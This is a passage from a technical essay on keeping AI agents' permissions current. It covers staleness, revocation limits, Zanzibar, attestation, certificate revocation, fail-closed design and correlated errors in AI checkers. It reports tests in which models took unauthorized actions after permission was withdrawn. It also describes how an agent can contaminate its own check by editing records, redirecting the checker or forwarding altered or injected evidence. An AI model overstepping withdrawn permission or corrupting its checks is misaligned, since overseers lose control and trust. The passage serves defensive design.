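| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's service refused the remaining requests as possible cyber misuse.

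The column without a signal overstates the models' failures. In 22 of the 36 cases, none of the ordinary tools could have revealed the change, so any model that finished the task was bound to break the rule. In the other 14, the model could have discovered the change by rereading the record. GPT-5.6 still finished the task without authorization in 8 of those 14 cases, Sonnet in 9 and Gemma in 13.

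The three stronger models nearly always obeyed a notice. A status tool helped only if the model used it. GPT-5.6 looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorized actions fell from 25 to 2. Sonnet did so in only 12 runs and improved much less. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, it sent the final request together with the preparatory one, before any notice could arrive. The order of the steps caused these failures, so a greater tendency to obey notices would not have prevented them.

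The tasks were synthetic and each model attempted each one once per condition, so the exact rates may not carry over to ordinary work. But however good the model is, a notice can't help when the change comes after its last turn, and only the enforcement point can then catch it. When the test service checked permission in the same step as the action, no unauthorized action went through. This was expected, because the service and the scoring program applied the same rule.

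Ordinary tests of agents can miss these failures. In three customer service tasks from tau2-bench's predecessor, τ-bench, Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission just before the agent changed the customer's record. Four of the models made the change in all 12 of their runs, and the benchmark's scorer counted every run as a full success. The scorer compares only the final database with the expected one, so it can't detect whether a change was permitted.

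A refusal doesn't have to end the task. In a coding experiment, GPT-5.6, Fable and Sonnet fixed bugs and tried to publish the result after losing permission to change the live version. The protected service refused all 12 attempts. After 11 of these refusals, the models published to a test version instead. They had separate permission to do this, and their instructions named the test version as the fallback.

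How well a check works depends on which facts it covers. In a later preprint, *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, Shu (2026) tested 4,403 actions that had become invalid after approval. Relying only on an earlier check let all of them through. Checking only that the action was unchanged let through 61%, and checking only the state and the permission let through 39%. The full combination of checks stopped all of them and still allowed all 5,899 valid actions. But the same mechanism let through 25% of the invalid effects in a set of attacks designed by other researchers, because some of those attacks involved facts it did not check.

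### Effects that cannot be joined to the check

Some actions take effect in systems where neither the agent nor its operator can attach a condition. An email server doesn't check the buyer's approval service at the moment it delivers a message, and a bank in another country won't let a customer lock its accounts while a purchasing system decides whether to proceed. A company can't include its own approval record and another firm's ledger in a single transaction unless the other firm supports this.

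Mohammadi and colleagues sort an agent's actions by whether their software, Atomix, can cancel them afterwards or hold them back. In their example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. The agent can make the reservations at once because Atomix can cancel them if a later step fails. Atomix holds the email until all the actions are ready to become final, and discards it if the flight booking fails. In a test with 500 valid and 500 invalid emails, Atomix released all the valid ones and none of the invalid ones.

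Neither technique guarantees that either all the effects happen or none do. The hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and other guests may have seen the room as taken in the meantime. Holding the email still leaves a gap between the final check and sending, though a much shorter one. If a job includes two irreversible actions at different companies, such as two bank transfers, the first may succeed and the second fail. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that no software above the level of the tools can prevent this, so Atomix reports it to the operator as a partial result. Atomix also depends on somebody labelling each action correctly. If a tool that sends email is labelled as reversible, the email goes out immediately.

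For an order with another firm, the buyer's company can at least make sure that every attempt to withdraw approval gets a definite answer. Just before the agent sends the order, the enforcement point would mark the approval as used, with a conditional write to the company's approval record. A withdrawal would be another conditional write to the same record, so only one of the two can succeed. If the withdrawal comes first, the enforcement point refuses the order. If the approval has already been marked as used, the approval service tells the buyer at once that it is too late to withdraw and that they need to cancel with the supplier.

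This leaves the case where the enforcement point marks the approval as used and the connection then fails. The approval record can't show whether the supplier received the order, so the verdict is undetermined until somebody reads the supplier's ledger. The company can make such cases less costly by agreeing with the supplier on a period, perhaps an hour, when it can cancel any order for free. It can't get the same protection for an email, because the recipient may read it within seconds.

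## When the source is out of date

An agent that rereads the buyer's approval just before ordering can still make a mistake if the answer it receives is out of date. An answer's *staleness* is the time by which it lags behind the facts, and it has two causes. A stored copy can lag behind the record, as when a gateway keeps using an approval it looked up ten minutes ago. The record itself can also be out of date, as when the buyer has told a colleague to stop the orders but nobody has entered the change.

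Rereading a record reveals changes made since the agent last read it, but doesn't help if the record itself is out of date. In a *StateAct* task with forty sales leads, a newer email had superseded one customer record. If the agent had reread that record a second before finishing, it would have found the same outdated status. The researchers chose this run to illustrate a success, so it is little evidence of how often agents catch such errors.

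Catching an outdated record usually takes a second source closer to the event, and a rule for which source to trust when they disagree. That shouldn't always be the newest one. A salesperson's email may be good evidence of a lead's status, but an email from the same person shouldn't raise the purchasing agent's spending limit. It also helps if each entry records both when the fact was true and when somebody entered it, because a stock figure entered this morning may come from a count made last Friday.

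### How old an answer can be

The delays add up. Let *R* be the longest time a change takes to enter the record, and *C* the longest time the record takes to reach the copy that answers the request. The *time to live* (TTL) is how long the recipient may keep using the answer. If each clock is within ε of the true time, the worst-case staleness is

*S* = *R* + *C* + TTL + 2ε.

The last term arises because one machine sets the expiry time and another reads it. If the first machine's clock is fast by ε and the second's is slow by ε, the recipient uses the answer for 2ε too long.

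Suppose the buyer withdraws approvals by phone and a clerk enters them within 30 minutes. Copies of the record update within 10 seconds, the gateway caches each answer for 5 minutes, and each clock is accurate to within a second. The agent could then act on a withdrawn approval for up to 35 minutes and 12 seconds. Removing the gateway's cache would still leave 30 minutes and 10 seconds. Letting the buyer withdraw approval directly in the system would cut the total to 5 minutes and 12 seconds. The cache's TTL is often the easiest delay to change because it is a setting, but here the clerk's delay matters far more.

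When one cache feeds another, their delays can add up. If the gateway gets its answers from another server that also stores them for 5 minutes, an answer can be 10 minutes old before the gateway discards it. To avoid this, the original source can timestamp each answer, and every cache can count the 5 minutes from that timestamp.

### Why the errors come together

If a fact changes at an average rate λ, the probability that it has changed since a reading of age *a* is

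1 − e^(−λ*a*),

the same formula as for the gap between a check and an action. For a fact that changes once in 30 days on average, an answer one hour old has a 0.14% chance of being out of date, or about one in 720.

That average doesn't show when the errors occur. Suppose a company's agents place 100 orders an hour, day and night, using a price list that is always an hour behind. They place 72,000 orders in 30 days. If the price changes once in that time, 100 orders, or 0.14% of the total, go out at the old price, all in the hour after the change.

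An audit of a single week would have about a 79% chance of including no price change and so finding nothing wrong. When a price did change, a clerk who could easily correct three bad orders a day would suddenly have a hundred. Comparing the agents with one another wouldn't help either, because they all read the same list and would all use the same wrong price.

For permissions, the average rate can also be misleading because the formula treats changes as independent of what the agent is doing. People often withdraw permission because an agent has started to misbehave, so the stored approval is most likely to be out of date when the agent is doing the most damage. How much an agent could do after a revocation is therefore worth considering, even if revocations are rare.

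### Time limits and use limits

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) uses a simulation to count the operations an agent completes after the issuer revokes its credential. In the main scenario, the agent updates sales records at 100 operations per *tick*, an abstract unit of time, and the issuer revokes the credential at the start.

| Method | Limit on operations | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
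| Credential expires after 60 ticks | *v* × TTL | 100 × 60 | 6,000 |
| Agent checks with the issuer every 23 ticks | *v* × (delay + interval) | 100 × (1 + 23) | 2,400 |
| Issuer sends a notice immediately | *v* × delay | 100 × 5 | 500 |
| Credential expires after 50 uses | *n* | 50 | 50 |

The first three limits are derived in the same way. An agent working at speed *v* completes *vT* operations in the time *T* between a revocation and the moment it takes effect. With a TTL, the worst case is a revocation just after the issuer has granted the credential, so *T* is the whole TTL. With periodic checks, the worst case is a revocation just after a check, so *T* is a full interval plus the time it takes to get an answer. With an immediate notice, *T* is only the delivery time.

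Unlike the other three limits, the use limit doesn't depend on how fast the agent works. If the agent has used *k* of its *n* operations when the issuer revokes the credential, it has *n* − *k* left, which is at most *n*. Once it has used those, it must ask the issuer for a new credential, and the issuer refuses. At 1,000 operations per tick, the other three limits would be ten times as high, but this one would still be 50.

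Parakhin lists a network delay of five ticks for this scenario but uses one tick to calculate the limit for periodic checks. With five, the limit would be 2,800, which doesn't change the ranking. All ten runs of each method gave identical results because nothing in the scenario was random. The simulation therefore confirms the arithmetic but isn't evidence about how real systems behave.

The difference between 6,000 and 50 unauthorized operations also depends heavily on the settings. At 100 operations per tick, a credential limited to 50 uses lasts half a tick, so the agent has to renew it 120 times as often as one that lasts 60 ticks. The number of unauthorized operations falls by the same factor. A TTL of half a tick would have reduced it just as much.

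The use limit works better than a TTL when an agent unexpectedly speeds up, perhaps because an attacker has taken control of it. For a slow agent, it can be worse. If the purchasing agent places two orders a day, a credential with 50 uses could keep working for 25 days after the buyer withdraws permission. In Parakhin's banking scenario, where ten agents each acted in only about half of the ticks, the use limit let through 32.3 unauthorized operations on average, compared with 29.9 for the TTL and 14.9 for immediate notice. A credential that expires at whichever limit comes first would cap unauthorized operations at the smaller of *v* × TTL and *n*.

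Parakhin also reports a 184-fold improvement over the TTL in a third scenario, in which the system revoked an agent's credential after a burst of unusual activity. But the TTL there was 3,000 ticks and the simulation lasted only 300, so no credential could have expired.

A more basic objection is that a count of operations doesn't measure harm. Parakhin's introduction cites a coding agent on the Replit platform that deleted a production database. A deletion like that may take a single command, so a limit of 50 uses would not have prevented it. With 50 uses, the purchasing agent could place $209,000 worth of orders like 7731. Parakhin acknowledges that a compromised agent could choose the 50 most harmful operations available.

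When a single action can do serious harm, it makes sense to limit each permission to one use, so the agent has to ask the issuer every time. This is a small burden for a purchasing agent that places a few orders a day. An agent that places many small orders could instead have a dollar limit and renew its permission after every $500 it spends. No kind of revocation erases what an agent has already read, so an agent that has copied 50 customer records still has them.

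### Sending changes to everyone with a copy

Immediate notice did well in Parakhin's main scenario because the issuer didn't wait for services to ask. As soon as the record changes, the issuer notifies every service that holds a copy, and each service deletes or updates its copy. But when no notice arrives, a service can't tell from that alone whether the record is unchanged or the connection has failed.

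*Zanzibar*, by Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, describes the Google system of the same name, which stores access lists for services including Drive, Calendar and YouTube. A service that keeps its own copy of these permissions can keep it current by subscribing to changes through an interface called Watch. The service specifies which permissions to follow and a starting time. Zanzibar returns every change since then, in order, with a marker giving the time up to which the list is complete.

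If the connection breaks, the service resumes from its last marker without missing any changes. The service can also use the marker to work out how old its copy may be, even when no permission has changed. If the latest marker is 40 seconds old, the copy may be missing changes made in the last 40 seconds, and a service that needs fresher information can stop relying on it. A time limit (TTL) on stored answers gives similar protection where notices have no such marker.

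An issuer could also wait for every recipient to confirm a notice before treating the revocation as complete, but Parakhin points out that a single offline agent could then hold up the process. Notices can also be slower than periodic checks. In the third scenario, a notice took 10 ticks to arrive, while the agent's next check happened to come about two ticks after the revocation. Periodic checks let through 10.8 unauthorized operations on average, compared with 108 for notices.

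### Permission checks at least as recent as the content

Most Zanzibar checks use slightly old data, because Google keeps copies of the permissions in more than 30 locations and fetching the latest version can mean contacting another region. Pang and colleagues were especially concerned about a consequence they call the *new enemy problem*. Alice removes Bob from a document's list of readers, then asks Charlie to add something to the document. If the system checks Bob against the old list, he can still read what Charlie added.

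Zanzibar prevents this as follows.

1. Alice removes Bob, and Zanzibar records the change with a timestamp *T*₁.
2. Charlie saves his addition. The document service asks Zanzibar whether Charlie may edit, and Zanzibar answers from the latest permissions. It also returns a token, called a *zookie*, that contains a time *T*₂ later than every permission change made so far.
3. The document service stores the token with the new text.
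4. Bob tries to open the document. The service sends the token to Zanzibar, which may use any copy of the permissions from a time *T*₃ as long as *T*₃ ≥ *T*₂.

Since *T*₁ < *T*₂ ≤ *T*₃, the copy must include Bob's removal. This works only if timestamps from different data centers are in the right order, which Google's Spanner database guarantees.

Zanzibar can use whichever copy is fastest, as long as it is at least as recent as the rule requires. If the token is more than ten seconds old, a nearby copy is usually recent enough. In a week of measurements from December 2018, checks with these older tokens were about a hundred times as common as those with newer ones, and their median response time peaked at about 3 milliseconds. Zanzibar also rounds the times of its checks to one or ten seconds so that many requests can share a stored result. This saves much work, but if the stored result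 is out of date, every request that uses it will have the same error.

Even with this guarantee, Bob may still be able to open the old text for a short time after Alice removes him, because the text's token is older than his removal. This is usually tolerable, since he could have read that text before. But forty filters bought after the buyer withdraws approval are a new expense, so an order is more like Charlie's edit than Bob's attempt to read. Zanzibar checks edits against the latest permissions, but the document service can save the edit in a separate step, so the gap described in "When facts change between the check and the action" remains.

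A company could still use the token for things its agents can access. Suppose the buyer removes the purchasing agent from a prepaid account and then adds $20,000 to it. If the account service stores a token with the new balance, every later check must use permissions recent enough to include the removal.

### Proving that attestation evidence is recent

Remote attestation needs stronger proof that its evidence is recent, because a compromised server could send evidence it saved before the compromise. The IETF's *RFC 9334* describes three ways for a verifier to determine when a server produced its evidence.

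A verifier can use a signed timestamp to check how old the evidence is. It subtracts the timestamp from the current time and rejects the evidence if the difference exceeds a threshold. The threshold has to allow for the largest permitted difference between the server's clock and the verifier's, or the verifier may reject fresh evidence. The server also needs a clock that an attacker can't change, and many of the protected areas inside processors don't have one.

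The second is a *nonce*, the random number that the verifier sends in the attestation example in "Verifying which system is running". If the verifier sends it at time *s* and receives it back, signed, at time *r*, the server must have signed the evidence between those two times, so the signature is at most *r* − *s* old when it arrives. Both times come from the verifier's clock, so no clocks need to be synchronized. However, this method requires an extra exchange of messages, and the verifier must remember every number it sends. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026) describes nonces as the common choice in current technology.

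A fresh signature can cover an old measurement. Suppose the company's server hashed the purchasing agent's prompt when it started nine days ago. It can sign that hash within two seconds of receiving a nonce, and the evidence will look two seconds old. To account for this, the server can also report the time δ between taking the measurement and signing it. The verifier then requires

(*r* − *s*) + δ < threshold.

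This is useful only if the verifier trusts the protected part of the server to report δ correctly. As with the sales lead, the problem is a new reading of an old fact.

The third way uses *epoch identifiers*. A distributor sends the same new identifier to everyone at intervals, say every minute, and servers include the latest one in their evidence. Because identifiers reach some machines later than others, the verifier may also accept the previous one. Evidence can then be almost two minutes old, plus any delay in delivering the identifiers. This method suits large groups of machines, since the verifier needs neither synchronized clocks nor a separate nonce for each server. Signing the identifiers prevents forgery, but an attacker can still delay them on their way to the verifier and make it accept evidence from before a server was compromised.

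With any of the three, the result has to be fresh when the agent acts as well as when it connects. If the gateway accepts results for up to an hour and receives one at 9:00, it should ask for another before letting through an order at 14:00, even if the connection has stayed open. The server could also change immediately after signing. The IETF acknowledges that no freshness check rules this out, so the verifier can only decide how much delay to accept.

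### What happened with web certificates

Web security has tried several of these methods on a very large scale. A certificate authority signs a certificate that links a website's name to a cryptographic key. A browser can verify the signature without contacting the authority, as with a self-contained token. If someone steals the website's key, the authority has to revoke the certificate, and news of the revocation has to reach browsers.

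Certificate authorities first published *revocation lists*. A browser that relies on one has information only as recent as its last download of the list. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) was supposed to be more current, since it let a browser check one certificate with the authority during each visit.

However, browsers generally carried on if they got no answer, which Helme, a security researcher, calls *soft-fail*. This was understandable, because the servers that answered these requests were known for being overloaded and unstable, according to heise online's *Schedule published*. A browser that insisted on an answer would have blocked many legitimate sites. But an attacker who can intercept a visitor's traffic and use a stolen key can often block the status request too, so the check tended to fail during the attacks it was meant to stop.

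A later design, Must-Staple, would have required the website itself to obtain a recent signed status from the authority and send it with its certificate. Browsers would have refused the site if the status was missing. Helme writes that Must-Staple wasn't popular because it made a site's availability depend on a server its owner didn't control.

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, because each request told the authority which website someone at a particular internet address was visiting. The other reason was the cost and complexity of running the service, which received about 340 billion requests a month at its peak. Soft-fail made the shutdown easier, though it was not a stated reason. Let's Encrypt's *Intent to End OCSP Service* calls it fortunate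 that most software would keep working without an answer, but this also means the revocation checks were probably not stopping many attacks.

Some users depended on the service. Google's certificate authority postponed shutting down its OCSP service until 1 May 2026 after customers asked for more time, according to Google Trust Services' *OCSP Support Update* (2025). The privacy problem would also arise with agents, because an issuer that answers a status request for every order learns when each agent is buying and from whom.

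Let's Encrypt now publishes revocations only as lists, the older method, and is shortening the life of its certificates to rely less on revocation. Since January 2026, websites have been able to choose certificates that last 160 hours. McPherrin (2026) explains in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* that revocation is so unreliable that a stolen key may remain usable until the certificate expires, which can take up to 90 days. The shorter certificates cut that maximum to just under a week.

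Certificate lifetimes are shrinking gradually. According to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, the vast majority of its certificates still lasted 90 days in July 2026. Let's Encrypt will reduce the maximum to 45 days by February 2028, ahead of an industry limit of 47 days from March 2029.

A new certificate can be based on old information. Before issuing one, the authority verifies that the applicant controls the website's name, but it may reuse that result for a set period. The information behind a certificate can therefore be as old as the reuse period plus the certificate's lifetime. In *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*, Let's Encrypt explains that it is shortening both periods. An agent's token has the same weakness if the issuer keeps renewing it without checking the buyer's current decision.

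Short lifetimes also make the issuer's availability more important. When Let's Encrypt temporarily stopped issuing certificates on 8 May 2026, websites with valid certificates kept working, but nobody could renew, according to the software company mySites.guru (2026). Most sites with 90-day certificates renew after 60 days, leaving 30 days to wait out a problem. A site that renews a 160-hour certificate at the same point in its life has about 53 hours. A purchasing agent with a ten-minute token would have a little over three minutes, so even a brief outage could stop its orders. The shortest TTL a company can use therefore depends on how reliable the issuer is and on what the company has decided to do when the issuer doesn't respond.

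## When the source is wrong, unreachable or not independent

When the issuer of a permission doesn't respond, the verdict is undetermined, but the enforcement point still has to handle the agent's order. It *fails closed* if it refuses the order and *fails open* if it lets the order through. It can also let the agent continue with reduced powers, for example by allowing it to prepare orders but not send them.

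### Refusing, allowing or doing less

Security engineers usually favour refusal. arc42's *Fail-safe defaults* traces the principle to Saltzer and Schroeder, who argued in 1975 that a system should base access on permission, so a check that never finishes grants no access. Engineers of physical machines follow a similar rule, that a valve closes or a brake engages when the power fails, and both rules assume that stopping is safe.

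Stopping a purchase is usually safe, but stopping a car isn't always. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that replies were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society describes robotaxis blocking one another.

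Waiting may have been cautious for each car, but a street full of waiting cars can hold up an ambulance. Waymo had introduced the confirmations during its early deployment and not yet adapted them to its larger fleet. Its remedy was to give the cars more information about outages so that they could make decisions without confirmation more often.

On 12 June 2025, Google's Service Control program, which checks requests to Google's cloud services against policies and usage quotas, crashed. A policy change with blank fields had reached every region within seconds, and the crash made valid requests fail too. Engineers disabled the faulty part within 40 minutes, but recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in one large region. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), by Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces the incident report, in which Google promises to make Service Control fail open, so that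 requests still go through when a check fails.

Allowing requests when a check fails to run is sensible for quotas, because the worst likely result is that some customers use more than their share for a few hours. Doing the same for permissions would let in anyone who could stop the check from running. The right choice therefore depends mainly on how much harm a wrong action would do.

| Kind of action | When the source doesn't answer | Example |
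|---|---|---|
| Cheap and reversible | Continue within a small limit and check later | Reserve filters that the supplier will release for free |
| Irreversible | Fail closed and hold the request | Send a bank transfer |
| Safety-critical | Switch to a tested fallback that doesn't need the source | Bring a moving robot to a stop in a clear area |

The limit on reversible actions should apply to their total, since a thousand small reservations could tie up a supplier's entire stock. Reading can also do harm, because nobody can take back a customer list that an agent has sent elsewhere. The *Fail-closed behavior guide* for a small open-source agent gateway makes a similar distinction. When the gateway's event log is full, it refuses high-risk actions and anything that would change a record, but still processes low-risk reads.

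Staff also need to know what to do next. When communications are lost, Open Security Architecture's security control *SI-17 Fail-safe Procedures* calls for alerting operators and giving them specific instructions. For held orders, the instructions should require a new check before release, because the buyer may have withdrawn approval during the outage.

### What refusal costs

Suppose the purchasing agent can order only when it can reach the supplier's ledger, the buyer's approval server, the credential issuer and the attestation verifier. If each is available 99.9% of the time and their outages are independent, all four are available for

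0.999⁴ ≈ 0.996,

or 99.6% of the time. The agent loses about 2.9 hours in a 730-hour month, compared with 44 minutes if it needed only one source.

*The Calculus of Service Availability* gives Google's internal rule of thumb that each critical dependency should have one more nine of availability than the service that relies on it. Four sources at 99.99% would add about 18 minutes to the agent's downtime each month. The article counts a shared component only once, so if the approval server and the credential issuer use the same database, that database's downtime is not added twice.

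AWS's *Availability with dependencies* warns that such calculations give only a rough order of magnitude. If all four sources always failed together, the agent would lose 44 minutes a month. Shared infrastructure can therefore reduce downtime for an agent that needs every source, but sources that fail together can't back one another up. During Google's outage, its status page was also down, so the company didn't post its first notice until about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers had no warning because their monitoring also ran on Google Cloud.

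### Emergency overrides

If refusal could cause serious harm, an organisation may let people bypass the check. Hospitals call this *break-the-glass* access. It lets a doctor open an unconscious patient's record without consent. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* lists the usual conditions: a stated reason, an automatic log entry and a review afterwards.

Those conditions do little if people use the override routinely. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined a hospital system's access logs and found overrides too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. The log was too large, and many of the stated reasons too uninformative, to audit for misuse. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient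 records by authorizing themselves.

Much of this is probably done for convenience rather than out of malice. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on hospital medicine cabinets, found that queues led some nurses to work around the normal procedure. But a non-urgent override still skips the pharmacist's check. Punishing the nurses wouldn't shorten the queues, so the hospital also has to make the normal procedure faster.

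Criminals exploit overrides by inventing emergencies. Companies can answer an emergency data request from the police immediately, without the usual review. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) describes criminals sending these requests from hacked government email accounts. Some claimed a person would suffer greatly or die unless the company replied. PayPal refused one fraudulent request even though it included a case number and a legal code.

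The FBI recommends contacting both the sender and the authority behind a suspicious request. The reviewer should look up the authority's number independently, since a reply to a hacked account goes to the criminal. The purchasing agent's override would be safer if only a named person could use it, for one order at a time and up to a fixed amount. An agent that could declare its own emergencies would have no effective limit, because a malicious web page could persuade it that there was an emergency.

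Failing open can become an override for anybody able to cause an outage, as browsers' ignored certificate checks showed.

### Common-cause failure

A second check can catch errors that an unreliable first check misses. If each check misses 1% of errors and their failures are independent, both miss the same error in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%, of cases. The real rate can be much higher if there is a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault defeats both checks.

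*Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, gives definitions that differ on timing. The nuclear industry's definition requires the faults to exist together or within a short interval, while NASA's covers a whole mission. For two checks on the same order, the relevant question is whether both fail on that order.

The *beta-factor model* assigns a share β of each check's failures to causes that affect all the checks. If each check fails with probability *p*, two checks fail together with probability

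β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

With *p* = 1% and β = 10%, the probability that both checks fail is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%. That is about eleven times what it would be if the checks were independent, and nearly all of it comes from the shared causes. A third check with the same weakness would hardly reduce it.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two checks both fail | Three checks all fail |
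|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 5% | 0.059% | 0.050% |
| 10% | 0.108% | 0.100% |
| 15% | 0.157% | 0.150% |

Engineers may underestimate β. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggested β values of 11% to 20% for valves, detectors and similar equipment, where an industry handbook had used 5% to 7%. The results varied greatly between installations, and figures for valves don't transfer to software. But a company that has never looked for shared faults in its software checks has little reason to assume a lower value.

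### A second model as the checker

Companies often use a second language model to check the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one-third expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random.

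Models from different suppliers can make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. More accurate models also shared more of their errors. When one model graded another, it marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer, so it tended to overrate weaker models.

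These models are now old, but newer ones share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, they estimate the equivalent number of independent judges as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Ten judges built from five open-weight models had an average correlation of 0.21, so together they gave about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three gave about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

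The three models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Two such judges that are each wrong on 8% of pairs would both be wrong on 0.64% of pairs if their errors were independent, but on about 4.9% at 7.7 times that rate. When one was wrong, the other would make the same mistake about 60% of the time.

Some of these shared errors could be mistakes in the labels, because judges that correctly disagree with a wrong label are all counted as wrong. Randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among the ten open-weight judges. The three stronger models disagreed with the labels on only about 8% of pairs, so wrong labels could matter more for them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between general language models and specialised judging models, but could not separate the effects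 of shared training from those of disagreement among the human raters.

Adding weaker judges that make different errors has mixed results. On the main dataset, six frontier judges were equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and adding five open-weight judges raised this to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the larger group did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

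A checker also needs to be good at finding the particular fault it is checking for. In a small test in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the strongest judge overall but ranked last at noticing omissions, while GPT-4o-mini, the weakest overall, tied for first. That order could be chance, since the test had 50 items and only ten points separated the best from the worst. The result is still a reason to test a checker on omissions before relying on it to find them.

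A ledger query is a better second check for order 7731 because it fails for different reasons. It may time out or return an old copy, but it won't misread "request received" as an acceptance. Zhu and Cai likewise recommend comparing the observed state with the task instead of asking the same model whether it succeeded.

### When the agent affects its own check

A check that reads a database and uses no model can still lose its independence. The agent can contaminate it in three ways, none of which requires intent to deceive.

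- *Writing to the record.* The agent has permission to tidy up order notes in the company's database, and the same permission lets it change an order's status to "confirmed". The checker then reads the agent's own entry.
- *Choosing which copy is read.* The agent gives the checker a link to the order page, but the link leads to the supplier's test site. The order exists there, so the check passes.
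- *Supplying the evidence.* The agent forwards a confirmation email that it has summarised or altered. If the checker is a language model, text in the email may also contain instructions to approve the order.

*Write separation* deals with changes to the record. The agent's login can place orders but can't edit their status, while the checker's login can only read. The company also has to look for indirect ways the agent could change the status, such as an import program that copies the agent's notes into the status field overnight.

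To control which copy is checked, the company can fix the source's address when the buyer grants permission. The approval would name the supplier's live ledger and the key that identifies it, and the checker would ignore any address in the agent's report. If the supplier moves its ledger, someone with authority over the approval must enter the new address, so that the agent can't redirect the check by reporting a move.

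The checker should also fetch the evidence itself. *StateAct* partly meets this requirement by rejecting evidence that the agent made. If the evidence is a history of actions, the company can use a signed *append-only log*, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones unnoticed.

The hash chain that Dai and colleagues tested is one way to build such a log. By itself, it doesn't stop an operator who controls the whole log from changing an entry and recomputing every later hash. If the operator signs the newest hash at intervals and sends it to outside parties, they can detect a later change to the entries it covers, because the altered log no longer produces the hash they kept. Public logs of web certificates arrange the hashes in a tree, so a reader needs only about 20 hashes to confirm that a log of a million entries contains a particular one.

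The log reveals later changes to an entry, but Dai and colleagues' test showed that it can't reveal whether the entry was false when first written. Whoever writes the log therefore has to observe the event independently of the agent.

### A source that is recent and wrong

A fresh answer from an outside source may still be false. A satellite navigation receiver, for example, works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The signals travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so one that arrives a microsecond late makes its satellite seem about 300 metres farther away. In *spoofing*, an attacker broadcasts imitation signals strong enough for the receiver to follow. The receiver keeps calculating new positions, but they are wrong because it is using the imitation signals.

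Dead reckoning can expose a sudden jump in a ship's position fixes, but an attacker can shift them gradually instead. In the earlier example with *Q* = 1 and *R* = 4, a genuine fix typically differs from the estimated position by about 2.6 units. If the attacker moves the false position another quarter of a unit at every step, the estimate follows the false fixes and the average gap grows by only about 0.6, which is hard to notice among ordinary errors. After 100 steps, the ship is about 25 units from where the navigator thinks it is, compared with a typical error of 10 without any fixes.

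Limits on the age of an answer can't detect this attack. Signed satellite messages make forgery harder, but an attacker can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them after a delay. A lighthouse sighting or depth measurement is more useful because the false signal doesn't affect it.

### Omission and inconsistent answers

A source can also mislead without sending a false document. It may withhold a record (*omission*) or give different answers to different people (*equivocation*). Checking signatures doesn't detect either, because a missing record has no signature to check and two conflicting records can both have valid ones.

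*Multi-Source Corroboration for AI Agent Discovery* (Chandra, 2026) proposes comparing several registries of AI agents. This July 2026 Internet-Draft is one person's proposal and has not been adopted as an internet standard. It has a reference implementation, but the draft reports no trials showing how often the method catches dishonest registries.

Suppose the buyer's company wants the public key of a supplier's ordering agent and asks three registries.

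1. The checker classes each answer as present, absent or error. A timeout is an error and doesn't count as absence.
2. It puts the answers into a standard form, so that two ways of writing the same web address don't look like a conflict.
3. It compares them. If two registries list the agent and a third has no record of it, the checker reports an omission. If the registries give different keys, it reports the difference.
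4. It asks the same registry from more than one network location. Different answers from one registry count as equivocation.
5. It signs a record of the result, even if everyone agreed, so that the company can later show that the check took place.

With fewer than two usable answers, the result is "insufficient". A disagreement is only "suspected" at first, because an honest registry may need time to receive an update. The procedure doesn't establish which registry is right, since a registry with no record of the agent might be the only one that has processed its removal.

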